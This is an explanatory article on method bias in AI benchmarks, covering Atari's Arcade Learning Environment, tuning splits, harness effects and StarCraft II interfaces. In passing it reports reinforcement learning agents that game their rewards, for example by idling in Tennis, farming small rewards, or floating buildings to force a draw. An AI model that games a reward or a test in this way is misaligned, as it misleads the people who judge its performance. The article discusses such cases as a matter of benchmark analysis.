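# Using commercial games made for human players to reduce method bias in AI benchmarks

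## What is method bias in an AI benchmark?

AI researchers compare systems by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark has method bias if it tends to make one kind of AI method look better than it would across the whole range of tasks the benchmark stands for. Much of this bias is accidental, because the people who write test tasks usually work on AI methods too and tend to write tasks their own methods can handle. One remedy is to use tasks made by people who had no AI method in mind. Commercial video games offer a large supply of these, since people outside AI research made them for human players and then sold or published them. The argument is that averaging a system's results over many such games should cancel out most of the bias that remains in any single game. The best-known benchmark of this kind, the Arcade Learning Environment, uses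 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977.

Method bias matters because of what benchmarks are used for. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, contrast a benchmark with the simulator an engineer uses to develop a controller for one particular robot. The engineer wants that controller, but a researcher who reports an Atari score doesn't necessarily want an Atari player. The score is a proxy for performance on a wider class of problems, which may be hard to specify. Voelcker and colleagues therefore propose that, at a minimum, an algorithm that does well on a benchmark should also do well on other environments with similar objectives.

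Game benchmarks have to compare different kinds of system. A reinforcement learning agent acts, receives a numerical score (the reward), and over many attempts changes its behaviour to increase that score. A planning system has a simulator of the task, so before each move it can test possible sequences of moves and pick the one with the best result. A language-model agent is a model trained on text, such as Claude or GPT, that repeatedly reasons about the situation, makes a move or calls a tool, and reads the result.

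### A ranking that flips

Suppose a delivery company wants software that steers a cart out of mazes, and two labs each offer a method. Lookahead is a planner with a copy of the maze; before each step it checks every route up to ten steps long. Learner uses reinforcement learning and gets 500 practice attempts at a maze before anyone grades it. The planning lab has written a test maze, Short, whose exit lies eight steps from the start. The learning lab has written Long, whose exit lies forty steps away. Each method then makes 100 graded attempts at each maze, and reaches the exit this many times:

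| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Lookahead | 100 | 20 |
| Learner | 80 | 70 |

A benchmark made only of Short ranks Lookahead first, and one made only of Long ranks Learner first. Both results are correct, but which one misleads the company depends on its real routes. If nearly all of them run well past ten steps, Short has a method bias towards Lookahead. If nearly all are brief errands, Long has a method bias towards Learner. Judging whether a benchmark is biased therefore requires some idea of what it is meant to represent, but researchers seldom justify their choice of benchmark.

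Neither lab cheated. The planning lab wrote a short maze because short mazes run quickly and show the method working. Experimenter's bias is the part of method bias that arises because the people who make a test have a stake in particular methods, or habits from working on them. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) use the term in *The Arcade Learning Environment* when they ask that an independent party create each test domain.

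### Five routes by which bias enters

A benchmark can be biased by who designs the tasks, who picks which tasks count, what interface the system gets, how the scorer combines the results, and how much a method's makers tune it to tasks they already know.

Small design choices in a benchmark task can determine which algorithm scores best. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over, and researchers use two popular versions of it, one from OpenAI's Gym collection and one from DeepMind's Control Suite. Both run on the same physics simulator, but the DeepMind version adds a joint, keeps each step's reward between 0 and 1, and lets an attempt continue after the robot falls. Voelcker and colleagues ran the same algorithms on both. On the Gym version, two algorithms that learn a model of the robot's dynamics, MBPO and ALM, matched or beat SAC, a popular algorithm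 that doesn't learn one. On the DeepMind version, SAC struggled and the other two earned no reward. The inventors of all three had published results on the Gym version. Gym's rule of ending failed attempts early doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because when Voelcker and colleagues switched it off, SAC and ALM scored about as before and only MBPO got worse. This evidence covers one robot and a few algorithms, and a newer model-learning algorithm, TD-MPC2, does well on the DeepMind Hopper. Still, someone who saw only the Gym results would have wrongly expected MBPO and ALM to do well on the DeepMind version, which sounds like the same task.

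The standard historical example involves two much smaller research tasks, Mountain Car and Acrobot. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed to climb out. Acrobot is a pendulum with two links, and the agent has to swing the free end up by applying a twist at the joint between them. Richard Sutton used both tasks in a 1996 paper on tile coding, a technique that lays overlapping grids over the few numbers that describe the state of the world. Mountain Car needs only two such numbers, the car's position and speed, and the agent receives them directly. A grid over two numbers takes little computation, but a grid over the thousands of pixels on a game screen is infeasible.

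Both tasks stayed in use for years. The Reinforcement Learning Competition, in which teams submitted agents for a common set of domains, began as a conference workshop in 2004. At the *Second Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition* (2008), a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Mountain Car and Tetris shared the first slot for talks about the domains. Four years later, Bellemare and colleagues still described Mountain Car and Acrobot as staples of the competition. They noted that researchers supplied the vast majority of its domains, so a typical domain reflected research already under way. Their argument rests on researchers' habits and incentives, and they did not estimate how much any method gained.

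The choice of tasks can change which algorithm wins a benchmark. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, studied ten algorithms that learn from recorded attempts, without further practice of their own. They tuned the algorithms on 114 datasets, 57 of them for continuous control (simulated robots and similar tasks), and found an overall winner on those 57. Then they drew random sub-benchmarks, 2,000 at each of four sizes. With ten datasets, a different algorithm came first on both of their summary measures 24.7% of the time. With twenty, this happened 15.45% of the time, and it took about 25 to bring the figure down to roughly 10%. These figures measure how often chance changes the winner, but someone choosing tasks could also favour an algorithm deliberately. When they searched the draws for ones that favoured particular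 algorithms, they found sets of ten to twelve datasets that put three different algorithms first by a margin. The original paper on Decision Transformer, one of those three algorithms, used twelve datasets in its continuous-control evaluation.

Choosing a task also means choosing how much practice the system gets. In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, Korkmaz (2026) found that an algorithm's rank on Atari games after 200 million frames of play is a poor guide to its rank after 100,000 interactions. Researchers testing new methods at 100,000 interactions had been comparing them with the leader at 200 million frames, as if it were also the strongest available baseline with that little practice.

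The interface is what the system sees of a task and how it acts in it, including pixels or text, buttons, pauses and access to a simulator. In the maze example, giving Lookahead a copy of the maze was an interface decision, and Lookahead could not run without it. For language-model agents, much of the interface is in the harness, the software around the model that gives it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its moves. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on the same 63 command-line tasks in several harnesses. In OpenHands, Claude solved 36 tasks and GPT 31. In PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT 38. One cause is that PI sets no default time limit on commands, so across two benchmarks 34 runs stalled on a final command that never returned. GPT, which sets its own time limits on most of its commands under PI, does well with so little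 help from the harness.

Some of these gaps may be noise. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), no harness leads consistently, harnesses affect pass rates only in particular pairings with models, and scores from ten runs of the same setup on a programming benchmark varied by up to 6 points. Claude's 8-point lead in OpenHands is not far outside that range, though its 30-point deficit in PI is much larger. The same paper cites a harness that scores 19.1% with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so a careless test-maker can badly distort scores without changing any tasks.

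A benchmark's designers also have to combine many scores into one, and their formula can change which method wins. In the maze example, if each exit in Short earns ten points and each exit in Long earns one, Lookahead beats Learner by 1,020 points to 870. If every exit earns one point, Learner wins by 150 to 120. If only the number of mazes won counts, they tie. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with temperatures. If two pairs of readings each have one value in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit, converting everything to Celsius can reverse which pair has the higher average. The scale of rewards is just as arbitrary. An agent in Mountain Car loses one point per time step, but the designer could as easily have chosen a thousand points or a thousandth of a point.

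They instead run two agents on matched trials and count how often one outscores the other, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter. When they pooled three kinds of task in their own data, the agent with the best average score did significantly worse in head-to-head comparison than the agent that won the most pairings. But a narrow win then counts as much as a large one.

### Method overfitting

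The fifth route is tuning. Nearly every AI method has settings that its makers choose by trial and error, such as its learning speed, its starting assumptions and how it represents its input. Method overfitting means tuning a method's design and settings to the known test tasks, so that its score overstates how well it will do on new ones. For example, the exit in Short is eight steps away, so Lookahead's makers could cut its search from ten steps to eight. Lookahead would then run faster and still score 100, but it would fail in a maze that needs nine steps.

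Method bias arises when a learning method becomes too specialised. It differs from the more familiar overfitting of data, where a trained model has in effect memorised its examples. Whiteson and colleagues call the problem "environment overfitting" in their 2011 paper and credit Emanuel Falkenauer, who wrote about "method overfitting" in 1998, with identifying it. They argue that reinforcement learning is especially prone to it. In ordinary supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, data are scarce and the designer remains unsure what the next batch will look like. In reinforcement learning, the designer usually has the simulator that will serve as the test and can try as many settings as they like beforehand, so the official run may reveal very little new.

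Mountain Car illustrates an extreme form of method bias. Researchers already know the best way to drive the car, and Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a "learning algorithm" that drives that way from the first attempt and never changes. No algorithm could beat it on Mountain Car, but it learns nothing and would fail on almost any other task. No researcher would submit it, but the same knowledge can influence honest work through many small decisions, and readers of the results can't tell whether an algorithm learns better or its designers knew the task better.

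Some specialisation is acceptable. The 2011 paper distinguishes fitting, or adapting a method to the range of tasks its makers care about, from overfitting, or adapting it to the test at the expense of that range. A helicopter controller can be well fitted even though it cannot play chess, but it is overfitted if it can hover only in the wind conditions of the test.

Tuning still changes rankings. Omi and colleagues tested algorithms at their published or recommended settings and again after a thorough search for better settings. On the 49 datasets where they could make this comparison, the algorithm IQL moved from behind another algorithm, BCQ, to ahead of it. Across the whole study, the choice of settings affected scores more than random variation between runs did in 92% of the cases they checked.

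As a remedy, Whiteson and colleagues proposed in 2011 that agents be tested on many environments instead of a single task. The evaluator defines a set of environments, Θ, and a probability distribution over it, µ, which together form a "generalized environment". The designer may tune the agent on environments sampled from µ, but each test trial uses a newly sampled one. In one competition domain that worked this way, an agent had to hover a helicopter in a wind that it did not know beforehand and that changed from trial to trial, so tuning it to any one wind gained nothing.

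They describe three versions. In the open version, the distribution is public, so researchers can compare results across years, but a designer can still tailor a method to that distribution when it only approximates the real conditions. In the secret version, researchers get only a few sample environments for tuning. This protects better against tailoring but needs a trusted third party to keep the distribution secret, which is feasible for a competition but probably not for a benchmark in long use. In the third version, a distribution is drawn at random before tasks are drawn from it, which removes the need for secrecy but may take too many trials to be practical.

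They used tile coding again to show that testing on many variants of a task could reveal an improvement that a single task hides. An ordinary tile coder needs the range of each input to be set in advance, so they built one that learns the ranges as it runs. The improvement is invisible on a single familiar task, because the designer can measure the ranges beforehand. They therefore generated families of variants of Mountain Car, Acrobot and a third research task, Puddle World, adding random noise and randomly stretching, shifting or inverting the inputs. For each approach, they tried 3,024 settings on 25 sampled variants of each task and ran the best on 100 new ones. The adaptive tile coder beat a version with one wide fixed range in all three families, and roughly matched a "cheater" version that was given the right range for every variant.

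The 2011 paper openly states that its distribution was designed to yield a comparison favouring the adaptive method, and the experiment produced one. Sampling protects against tuning to known tasks, and *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) still recommends that the environments for tuning and evaluation ideally be disjoint. But whoever defines Θ and µ can favour a method, just as the author of a single maze can. The 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition adopted generalized domains as part of a redesign meant to encourage robust learning methods, according to *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* (Whiteson, Tanner and White, 2010). The competition's organisers were reinforcement-learning researchers, and one of the six domains was Mountain Car.

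## Why might games made for human players be fairer tests?

The alternative to tasks set by researchers is to take them from people who have never had to publish a result about an AI method. Several groups of researchers made this case between 2011 and 2017, mostly in a few sentences each. Pieced together from their papers, it goes like this:

1. Researchers who write test tasks tend to write tasks that suit the methods they know.
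2. People outside AI research made commercial video games, and they made them to entertain human players.
3. So no researcher's stake in an AI method, or habits from working on one, shaped those games.
4. Players buy games that are interesting and that they can learn, and hundreds of very different ones exist. Commercial games therefore cover a wide range of worthwhile problems.
5. If an evaluator draws test games from this stock at random and without warning, developers can't tailor their systems to them.
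6. Therefore a benchmark built from commercial games will have less method bias than one that researchers write themselves.

The weakest step is the move from who made the games to how the games treat different AI methods.

### Where the argument came from

In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) discussed competitions in which researchers enter programs that play Pac-Man, Super Mario Bros or a car-racing game. They expected these comparisons to be "reasonably fair and reliable" because nobody had crafted the games to favour a particular algorithm. Game companies, competing to sell better games, had also produced a large supply of well-tuned problems as a side effect. Schaul and colleagues wanted a practical test of general intelligence, since an earlier definition scored an agent on every computable environment and so could not be calculated. They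 proposed using only games, but admitted that any such restriction introduces a bias. They also thought one game was not enough, and their main proposal was to sample new games from a formal language for describing them.

Bellemare and colleagues made the standard version of this argument in their paper on the Arcade Learning Environment, partly in response to the worry about method overfitting. They wrote that researchers should ideally compare general algorithms on tasks that are varied enough to support a claim of generality, each interesting enough to represent situations a system might face in practice, and each created by an independent party to avoid experimenter's bias. A benchmark can meet one of these criteria and miss another. Fifty imitations of Pac-Man by unrelated companies would be independent but hardly varied, and a lab could write fifty very different tasks that all suit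 its own method.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), by Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, including three of the original four authors, put the claim more strongly, stating that Atari games are "free of experimenter's bias". In the narrow sense of experimenter's bias, this is a fair description of how the games were written, but it is easy to misread as a claim that scores on Atari games are unbiased, which doesn't follow. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* still makes the original argument that professional designers made these games for people to enjoy, and that anyone who builds a new benchmark to test one specific ability risks bringing experimenter's bias back.

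### Two versions of Pong

The table-tennis game Pong shows what researchers leave out when they write a game themselves. Several groups had built their own versions to study reinforcement learning, and Bellemare and colleagues compared these with the Atari 2600 cartridge.

| | Research versions | Atari 2600 Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a game | 200 to 1,000 time steps | easily 10,000 time steps |
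| What the agent receives | usually 5 or 6 numbers; in one version, a 300×200 black-and-white image | a 160×210 colour screen that also shows both scores and the side walls |
| How the paddle moves | simple first-order motion | nonlinearly, and only on every other frame |

The most surprising difference is how the paddle moves. In a research version, an agent that knows the paddle's position and the direction it is being pushed can predict where it will go next. On the Atari, Bellemare and colleagues found by experiment that fully predicting the paddle's movement requires knowing the last 18 actions. At the console's 60 frames a second, that is about a third of a second of joystick input if each action lasts one frame. The paddle also moves only on alternate frames, so an agent can't tell from a single screen whether the paddle is about to respond.

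These details matter much more to some methods than to others. Tile coding can handle five numbers but not the 33,600 pixels of an Atari screen. A method that assumes the next screen depends only on the current screen and the latest action will mispredict the paddle. As a result, the best of the original screen-based learning agents lost Atari Pong by about 19 points on average, in a game that ends at 21. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, later got a similar kind of agent to win by about 20 to 15, mainly by having it record how far apart coloured objects were instead of their positions on the screen.

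The comparison supports the claim that outsiders' games contain difficulties researchers tend to remove. It doesn't show that the research versions favoured one method over another, because Bellemare and colleagues didn't run the same set of methods on both kinds of Pong. A test can also be harder without being fairer. They concede that the Atari game may look needlessly contrived, and mention other oddities, such as the speed of the enemies in Space Invaders, which changes nonlinearly with the number left. They think such quirks reflect the unexpected complexity of the problems people face. That is plausible for delayed and irregular controls, which real machines also have, but they don't test it.

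### Why a fun game might be a good test

The case for using commercial games also depends on the claim that whatever makes a game entertaining makes it a good measure of skill. Being independently made isn't enough to make a game worth using, since a spreadsheet is independently made too.

Togelius (2016), in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, argues that better-designed games are also better benchmarks. He reasons that much of the fun of a game lies in learning to play it, so players of a good game keep learning, and most people lose interest once they have nothing left to learn. His argument makes sense if the aim is to compare learners, since a game that everyone masters in ten minutes can't separate a good learner from an excellent one.

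Schaul and colleagues had already listed two useful features of games. Most games keep a score that rewards many small achievements, so it can distinguish two weak players as well as two strong ones. People also have to learn a game while playing it, so the difficulty usually rises gradually, and an agent with a little skill does a bit better than one with none. A test that almost everyone fails doesn't show these differences. In *General Video Game Playing as a Benchmark for Human-Competitive AI* (2015), Lehman and Miikkulainen blame this problem for the failure of chatbot contests, in which programs try to pass as human in conversation. Partial progress earned very little, so the winners tended to rely on prepared conversational tricks.

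Not all commercial games fit this picture. Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game in which the player explores a pyramid, awards points only rarely and after long sequences of correct moves, and the first agents that Bellemare and colleagues tested failed at it. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, an agent that did nothing scored best because it never lost a point. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can get its highest score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what a person would see as the point of the game. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap* recommends independently made environments partly to guard against such faulty rewards, but these cases suggest the protection is weak. People have reasons to play a game properly that the score doesn't reflect, such as boredom or wanting to see the next room, so a designer could leave flaws in the scoring without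 spoiling the game.

Chess is a problem for the broader claim. It has kept people learning for centuries, but Togelius points out that fairly simple programs beat every human at it using a very narrow range of abilities. Lehman and Miikkulainen call chess a cautionary tale because researchers once expected that playing it at a human level would require human-level AI.

### Independent does not mean neutral

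Method bias depends on how a test ranks methods, not on what its author intended. Suppose a puzzle magazine whose staff had never heard of AI had designed the maze called Short. We would have one less reason to suspect the maze, but Lookahead would still beat Learner there, and the result would still mislead a delivery company with long routes.

Something similar happened with Atari games. The original console had no source of randomness, and the software that emulates it is deterministic too, so the same button presses at the same moments always produce the same game. This hardly matters to human players, who can't repeat thousands of presses to within a sixtieth of a second, so designers had little reason to worry about it. A computer program can repeat them exactly, and some of the researchers behind the Arcade Learning Environment wrote an algorithm called the Brute to exploit this. The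 Brute stores the sequences of actions it has tried and the scores they earned, then replays the best one, occasionally adding a random action to look for a better score. Machado and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

They then changed the software so that, at each time step, there was a 25% chance that the previous action would be repeated in place of the new one. On the game Asterix, the Brute's average score dropped from 6,909 to 308, while that of DQN, a neural-network learner from DeepMind, dropped only from 3,501 to 3,123. So the unmodified games had unintentionally given a strong advantage to memorisation, which is almost useless where events don't repeat exactly. Researchers had to add randomness to these independently made games to make them fairer.

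The games' graphics gave some methods a subtler advantage. DQN scans the screen with small filters, which Liang and colleagues observe suit the small clusters of pixels that represented objects in early video games. DQN therefore succeeded partly because its built-in structure matched Atari graphics. Liang and colleagues tested this idea by giving much simpler agents some of the same structure. Recording relative distances between colours, the change that helped in Pong, was enough by itself for a simple agent to beat all four earlier screen-based methods on 41 of 53 games.

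Whether an advantage like this counts as method bias depends on which tasks the benchmark is meant to represent. Relative position probably matters in most visual tasks, as Liang and colleagues suggest, so a method that handles it well deserves some credit. But the ability to detect eight-pixel spaceships is less useful in other tasks.

Because commercial games are made independently of AI labs, there is reason to think that any bias in a game wasn't chosen to help the lab reporting results on it. The errors are therefore less likely to favour the same lab every time, which is why proponents want to average over many games. But game makers share habits, and if those habits happen to help one kind of method, using more games won't remove the advantage.

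### What independence leaves open

Independence addresses only one of the five ways bias enters a benchmark, which is task design. Researchers still choose the games, build the interface, combine the scores and tune their methods.

Researchers can still bias a benchmark through their choice of games, even if outsiders made all of them. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running experiments, describes a "designer's curse" in which researchers spend months with their own algorithm, finding environments where it does well and discarding those where it doesn't, but give rival algorithms no such care. This can happen with Atari games as easily as with environments the researchers build themselves. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap* reports that researchers use varied subsets of the Atari games to save computing time, and that the choice of subset can dramatically change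 how algorithms rank.

The interface can matter more than the game. Bellemare and colleagues let two planning methods try out moves in advance on a copy of the game, which no ordinary player can do. On 49 of 55 games, at least one planner beat every learning agent and simple baseline. On Asterix, the better planner scored 290,700 and the best learner 987. The planners took about 15 seconds to choose each action, which is far too slow for live play. Both kinds of method played the same games, so a benchmark's designer could put either kind on top by granting or refusing access to the copy.

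In the same paper, Bellemare and colleagues rescaled each game's scores against simple baselines and averaged them. One learning method, LSH, looked far better than the others on this average, but only because of its results in a single game, Zaxxon.

Tuning is the hardest of the four to stop, because anyone can prepare for a published game. Togelius describes a long-running competition built on a racing game called TORCS. In the early years, the leading entries used evolutionary algorithms to train neural networks that kept the car on the road. Later, most of the best entries used hand-written rules for this and learned only the shape of the track. The results improved each time, but much of the improvement came from clever engineering for one game. The Arcade Learning Environment's benchmark agents were specialised too. BASS, generally the strongest of the learning methods, relied on observations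 about Atari hardware and games, such as that backgrounds are often static and that a few colours are enough to tell important objects apart.

Lehman and Miikkulainen proposed a test in which a program would have to play a diverse, unannounced set of games from the vast library that already exists for consoles and computers. It would see and hear only what a human player does, and would use simulated versions of the same controllers. The organisers would rank all the entrants on each game and average the ranks. A program would reach human level if its average rank was better than that of half the people who played the same games. If the selection is random and the library is large and varied enough, it would be impractical for developers to write special rules for every game they might face.

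The proposal is two pages long and includes no trial of the contest, so its claim rests on reasoning alone. It calls for games to be drawn at random but also chosen strategically for diversity, so someone still has to decide what goes into the pool. It also suggests concessions to help current systems take part, such as starting with games for young children, or giving reinforcement learning agents the score directly so that they needn't work out what counts as progress. These concessions are sensible, but each leaves the organisers with a decision to make about the games or the interface.

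The protection against tuning in their scheme also comes from secrecy rather than independence. Hand-written solutions would fail just as surely if the organisers wrote all the games themselves and kept them hidden until the day, though the organisers' own habits would then shape the tasks. The Atari games are independent, but Togelius objects to them because the supply is finite, everyone has it, and developers can adjust a whole system to the games they know it will face.

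### When a laboratory helps build the interface

An outsider's game is harder to distinguish from a researcher's task when a game company and an AI lab work together. The best-known case is StarCraft II, a strategy game by Blizzard Entertainment. Players gather resources, construct buildings and armies, and win by destroying everything the opponent has built, while seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. In *StarCraft II* (2017), Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues from DeepMind and Blizzard turned the game into an environment for reinforcement learning. They made a strong form of the independence argument, writing that games are externally defined to be difficult and interesting for people, which ensures that the researcher hasn't tuned the challenge to make it easier for the algorithms under development.

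That is true of the game's rules, which Blizzard had refined for years for competitive human play, but much less true of the interface. In *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, Vinyals (2016) wrote that DeepMind had worked closely with the StarCraft II team on the software that connects programs to the game, and had developed a new image-based interface. DeepMind (2017) credited Blizzard with the connecting software and itself with PySC2, the toolset agents use to access that software.

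An agent in PySC2 receives a stack of simplified maps viewed from directly above, instead of the picture a human sees. One map shows the height of the ground, another the type of each unit, and so on. A person may need a key press, a held key and a mouse click to move a unit, but the agent does it in a single action. The agents in the paper acted about 180 times a minute, roughly the pace of an intermediate player. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that these inputs and actions "are natural for neural network based agents", which is what DeepMind was building. Their other aims included making it easier to learn from recordings of human games and preventing superhuman speed. They also played the game through the simplified maps themselves to check that it was still playable.

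Blizzard's *The StarCraft II API Has Arrived* lists a scripted interface alongside the image-based one. The scripted interface gives a program a list of all visible units and lets it command each one directly, which suits hand-written rules. Vinyals and colleagues say that using it in comparisons with human players counts as cheating, because people have to move a camera around to see their units. Whether an agent's results can be fairly compared with human results therefore depends on its interface.

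The release also included seven mini-games, which are tasks designed by researchers with the game's artwork. In one, nine marines fight four enemy creatures called roaches, and the agent gains ten points for each roach killed and loses one for each marine killed. In another, the agent has to build marines and can use only the few actions the task requires. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this task would be much harder with the full set of actions. A mini-game like this is about as independent of researchers' design choices as Mountain Car.

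The results from 2017 don't suggest that DeepMind had made the test easy for its own agents. On the roach mini-game, its best agents averaged about 100 points, compared with 41 for DeepMind's own human game tester and 215 for a top-ranked player. In the full game, no agent learned to win a match against the easiest built-in opponent. The most successful agent trained on wins and losses learned to lift its buildings into the air, out of the enemy's reach, until the 30-minute limit produced a draw. Most of those trained on Blizzard's running score, which human players see only at the end of a match, left their workers mining. Still, a test can be hard for neural networks and also give them an advantage over other methods. To find out whether this one does, someone would have to run several kinds of method through both interfaces, and the paper doesn't include that experiment.

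*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing AI on games "designed by humans for humans", but uses simplified remakes, citing copyright, incompatible platforms and contamination as reasons not to use the originals. The researchers started from about 7,500 popular titles, kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and a rating above 4.5 out of 5, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge which were suitable. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then wrote a simplified version of each of 100 games from a description, and the researchers played the results and asked for corrections. Human raters scored the similarity of the remakes' mechanics to the originals at 85.6 out of 100, against 16.8 for unrelated games.

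The ideas came from commercial designers, but a lab filtered them and Claude wrote the code. The researchers also limited every game to keyboard controls, partly because it is hard to get models to produce mouse movements. Even with this accommodation, the best of seven models reached only 8.5% of the median human score. Claude got no visible advantage from having written the code, since the top six models didn't differ significantly, but a small advantage would be hard to detect when every score is this low.

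## How does the Atari benchmark work, and which choices stay with researchers?

The Arcade Learning Environment runs the original code of Atari 2600 games, with added software that turns each game into a task an AI agent can practise on. Bellemare and colleagues published the environment with results for five learning methods and two planning methods. They also set a rule meant to stop researchers from tuning a method to the games they report results on. Applying the rule immediately showed that one method was brittle, but later researchers followed it only some of the time.

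### From a cartridge to a learning problem

An Atari 2600 cartridge typically holds 2 to 4 kilobytes of code, and the console has 128 bytes of working memory, slightly less than one text message. Except in a few games whose cartridges carried extra memory, those 128 bytes hold everything that changes during play, such as positions, timers and remaining lives. Stella, an open-source emulator, imitates the console's hardware closely enough to run the cartridge code on a modern computer. The Arcade Learning Environment connects Stella to an agent.

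At each step the agent receives a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with 128 possible colours for each pixel. It then picks one of 18 actions, which are the joystick's nine positions, each with or without the button pressed. Stella runs the game forward, and the agent gets a reward, usually the change in score since the previous frame. In Freeway, where the player walks a chicken across a busy road, the reward is 1 when the chicken reaches the far side and 0 otherwise. The console shows 60 frames a second, but the software can run up to 6,000, so five minutes of play can take as little as three seconds.

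An Atari cartridge displays its score for a person to read but cannot report it to another program. For each game, someone therefore has to write a short piece of code that works out the score and detects when the game is over. Even when the commercial game is unmodified, the agent therefore depends on a researcher's interpretation of what counts as points and what counts as the end.

An episode is one attempt at a game. It starts on the first frame after a reset and ends when the game is over. Some games may never end, such as Tennis if the agent keeps refusing to serve, so researchers can also set a time limit. Bellemare and colleagues set theirs at five minutes of play, or 18,000 frames. For DQN, its neural-network agent, DeepMind ended each practice episode as soon as the agent lost a life. Machado and colleagues cite evidence that this rule can lower scores, although it might teach an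 agent to avoid dying. They recommend ending an episode only when the game ends, because what counts as a life is game-specific information. Both rules were still common when they wrote.

### Fifty games for testing and five for tuning

On 12 July 2012, Wikipedia listed 381 Atari 2600 games. Bellemare and colleagues kept a game if it had its own Wikipedia page and a single-player mode, wasn't adult-themed or a prototype, and ran in their software. That left 123 games, and they drew 50 of them at random as a test set. They used five other games for tuning: Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

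None of these filters refers to an AI method, so it is hard to see how anyone could have used them to favour one. They do affect which games the sample represents. Games with their own Wikipedia page are presumably better known, and the single-player rule removes games that need two people. The random draw prevents cherry-picking among the remaining 123 games, but it doesn't make the sample representative of the 258 that the filters excluded. Three of the five tuning games are about shooting, which may have made the settings slightly better suited to shooters.

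The rule for using the two sets comes from supervised learning, where researchers train a model on one set of examples and test it on another. A method's designers may adjust its settings and even its design on the five tuning games. Ideally, they then run it once on the 50 test games and change nothing afterwards. The method still learns to play each test game by practising on it, so the games are unseen only in the sense that the designers haven't tuned anything on them. In the original experiments, each trial consisted of 5,000 practice episodes followed by 500 graded ones, and each score was an average over 30 trials. Whiteson and colleagues proposed secret distributions for competitions, but the names of the Atari test games are public, so the rule depends on researchers' self-restraint.

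The split revealed a problem with a method called DISCO, which is designed to recognise objects. Before practising, DISCO goes through 36,000 sample screens from the game, removes the static background and sorts the moving shapes into at most ten classes. It then learns from the positions and speeds of the objects. In Freeway the only classes it needs are chicken and car, so whatever it learns about one car applies to all of them. The table compares its average scores with those of the other four learning methods and of an agent that presses buttons at random.

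| Game | Role | DISCO | Other learning methods | Random presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | tuning | 755 | 860 to 987 | 288 |
| Seaquest | tuning | 422 | 509 to 665 | 108 |
| Space Invaders | tuning | 239 | 204 to 250 | 156 |
| Battle Zone | test | 0 | 12,751 to 15,820 | 2,920 |
| River Raid | test | 0 | 1,310 to 1,904 | 1,609 |
| Time Pilot | test | 0 | 1,728 to 3,741 | 3,459 |

DISCO often did much worse on the test games than on the five tuning games. On the tuning games, it scored between 61% and 96% of the best learning method's score, so those games alone would have made it look only slightly weaker. On the three test games shown here, it did worse than random button presses. Across all 55 games, BASS, the strongest learning method, did significantly better than DISCO on 48 and significantly worse on 5.

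Bellemare and colleagues concluded that DISCO was less robust than the other methods but did not identify the cause. One possible cause is that its assumptions fit the tuning games unusually well, because the paper illustrates the idea of a few repeated object classes with two of those games, Freeway and Seaquest. Even in Seaquest, however, DISCO put a life icon and the oxygen gauge in the same class as the fish.

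The evidence for the split is still weaker than it may look. The split exposed a weakness in a method that already ranked near the bottom, and it didn't overturn the top of the ranking, where BASS did well on both sets. The tuning games were also a poor test of whether a method had learned. In Beam Rider, Freeway and Space Invaders, a baseline that always or nearly always took the same action outscored all five learning methods.

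### What happens when an agent may rewind the game

The environment has a command that saves the complete state of a game and another that restores it, neither of which Atari owners had. A program can use them to try a move, see what happens, then go back and try something else. These commands allowed Bellemare and colleagues' two planners to come out ahead on 49 of the 55 games.

The simpler planner, breadth-first search, tries every possible sequence of actions, going one step deeper each time. With 18 actions to choose from, there are 104,976 possible sequences of four decisions, so a budget of about 100,000 simulated steps lets it look only a third of a second ahead. The other planner, UCT, tends to pick moves that were followed by more points on average in earlier simulations, but it adds a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. With 500 simulations per decision, UCT could look up to five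 seconds ahead.

In Seaquest, the player's submarine must pick up swimmers and surface before its air runs out, which requires planning far more than a third of a second ahead. Breadth-first search scored 288, the best learning method 665 and UCT 5,132. In Pong, where the learning methods lost heavily, UCT won every game 21–0. Access to the emulator didn't guarantee a good result, though. On H.E.R.O., breadth-first search scored about a fifth as much as the best learning method. Most of the planners' 49 wins came from UCT.

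The six exceptions were Freeway, Private Eye, Montezuma's Revenge, Venture, Berzerk and Bowling. In the first four, points are rare and come only after long sequences of moves, so a planner that searches a few seconds ahead usually finds no points. In Berzerk, repeating one fixed action scored 670, while UCT scored 554.

These planners also relied on the game pausing while they chose each action. A five-minute game contains 3,600 decisions, so at their pace one game could take 15 hours. A rule requiring real-time play would have excluded them without any change to the games' code.

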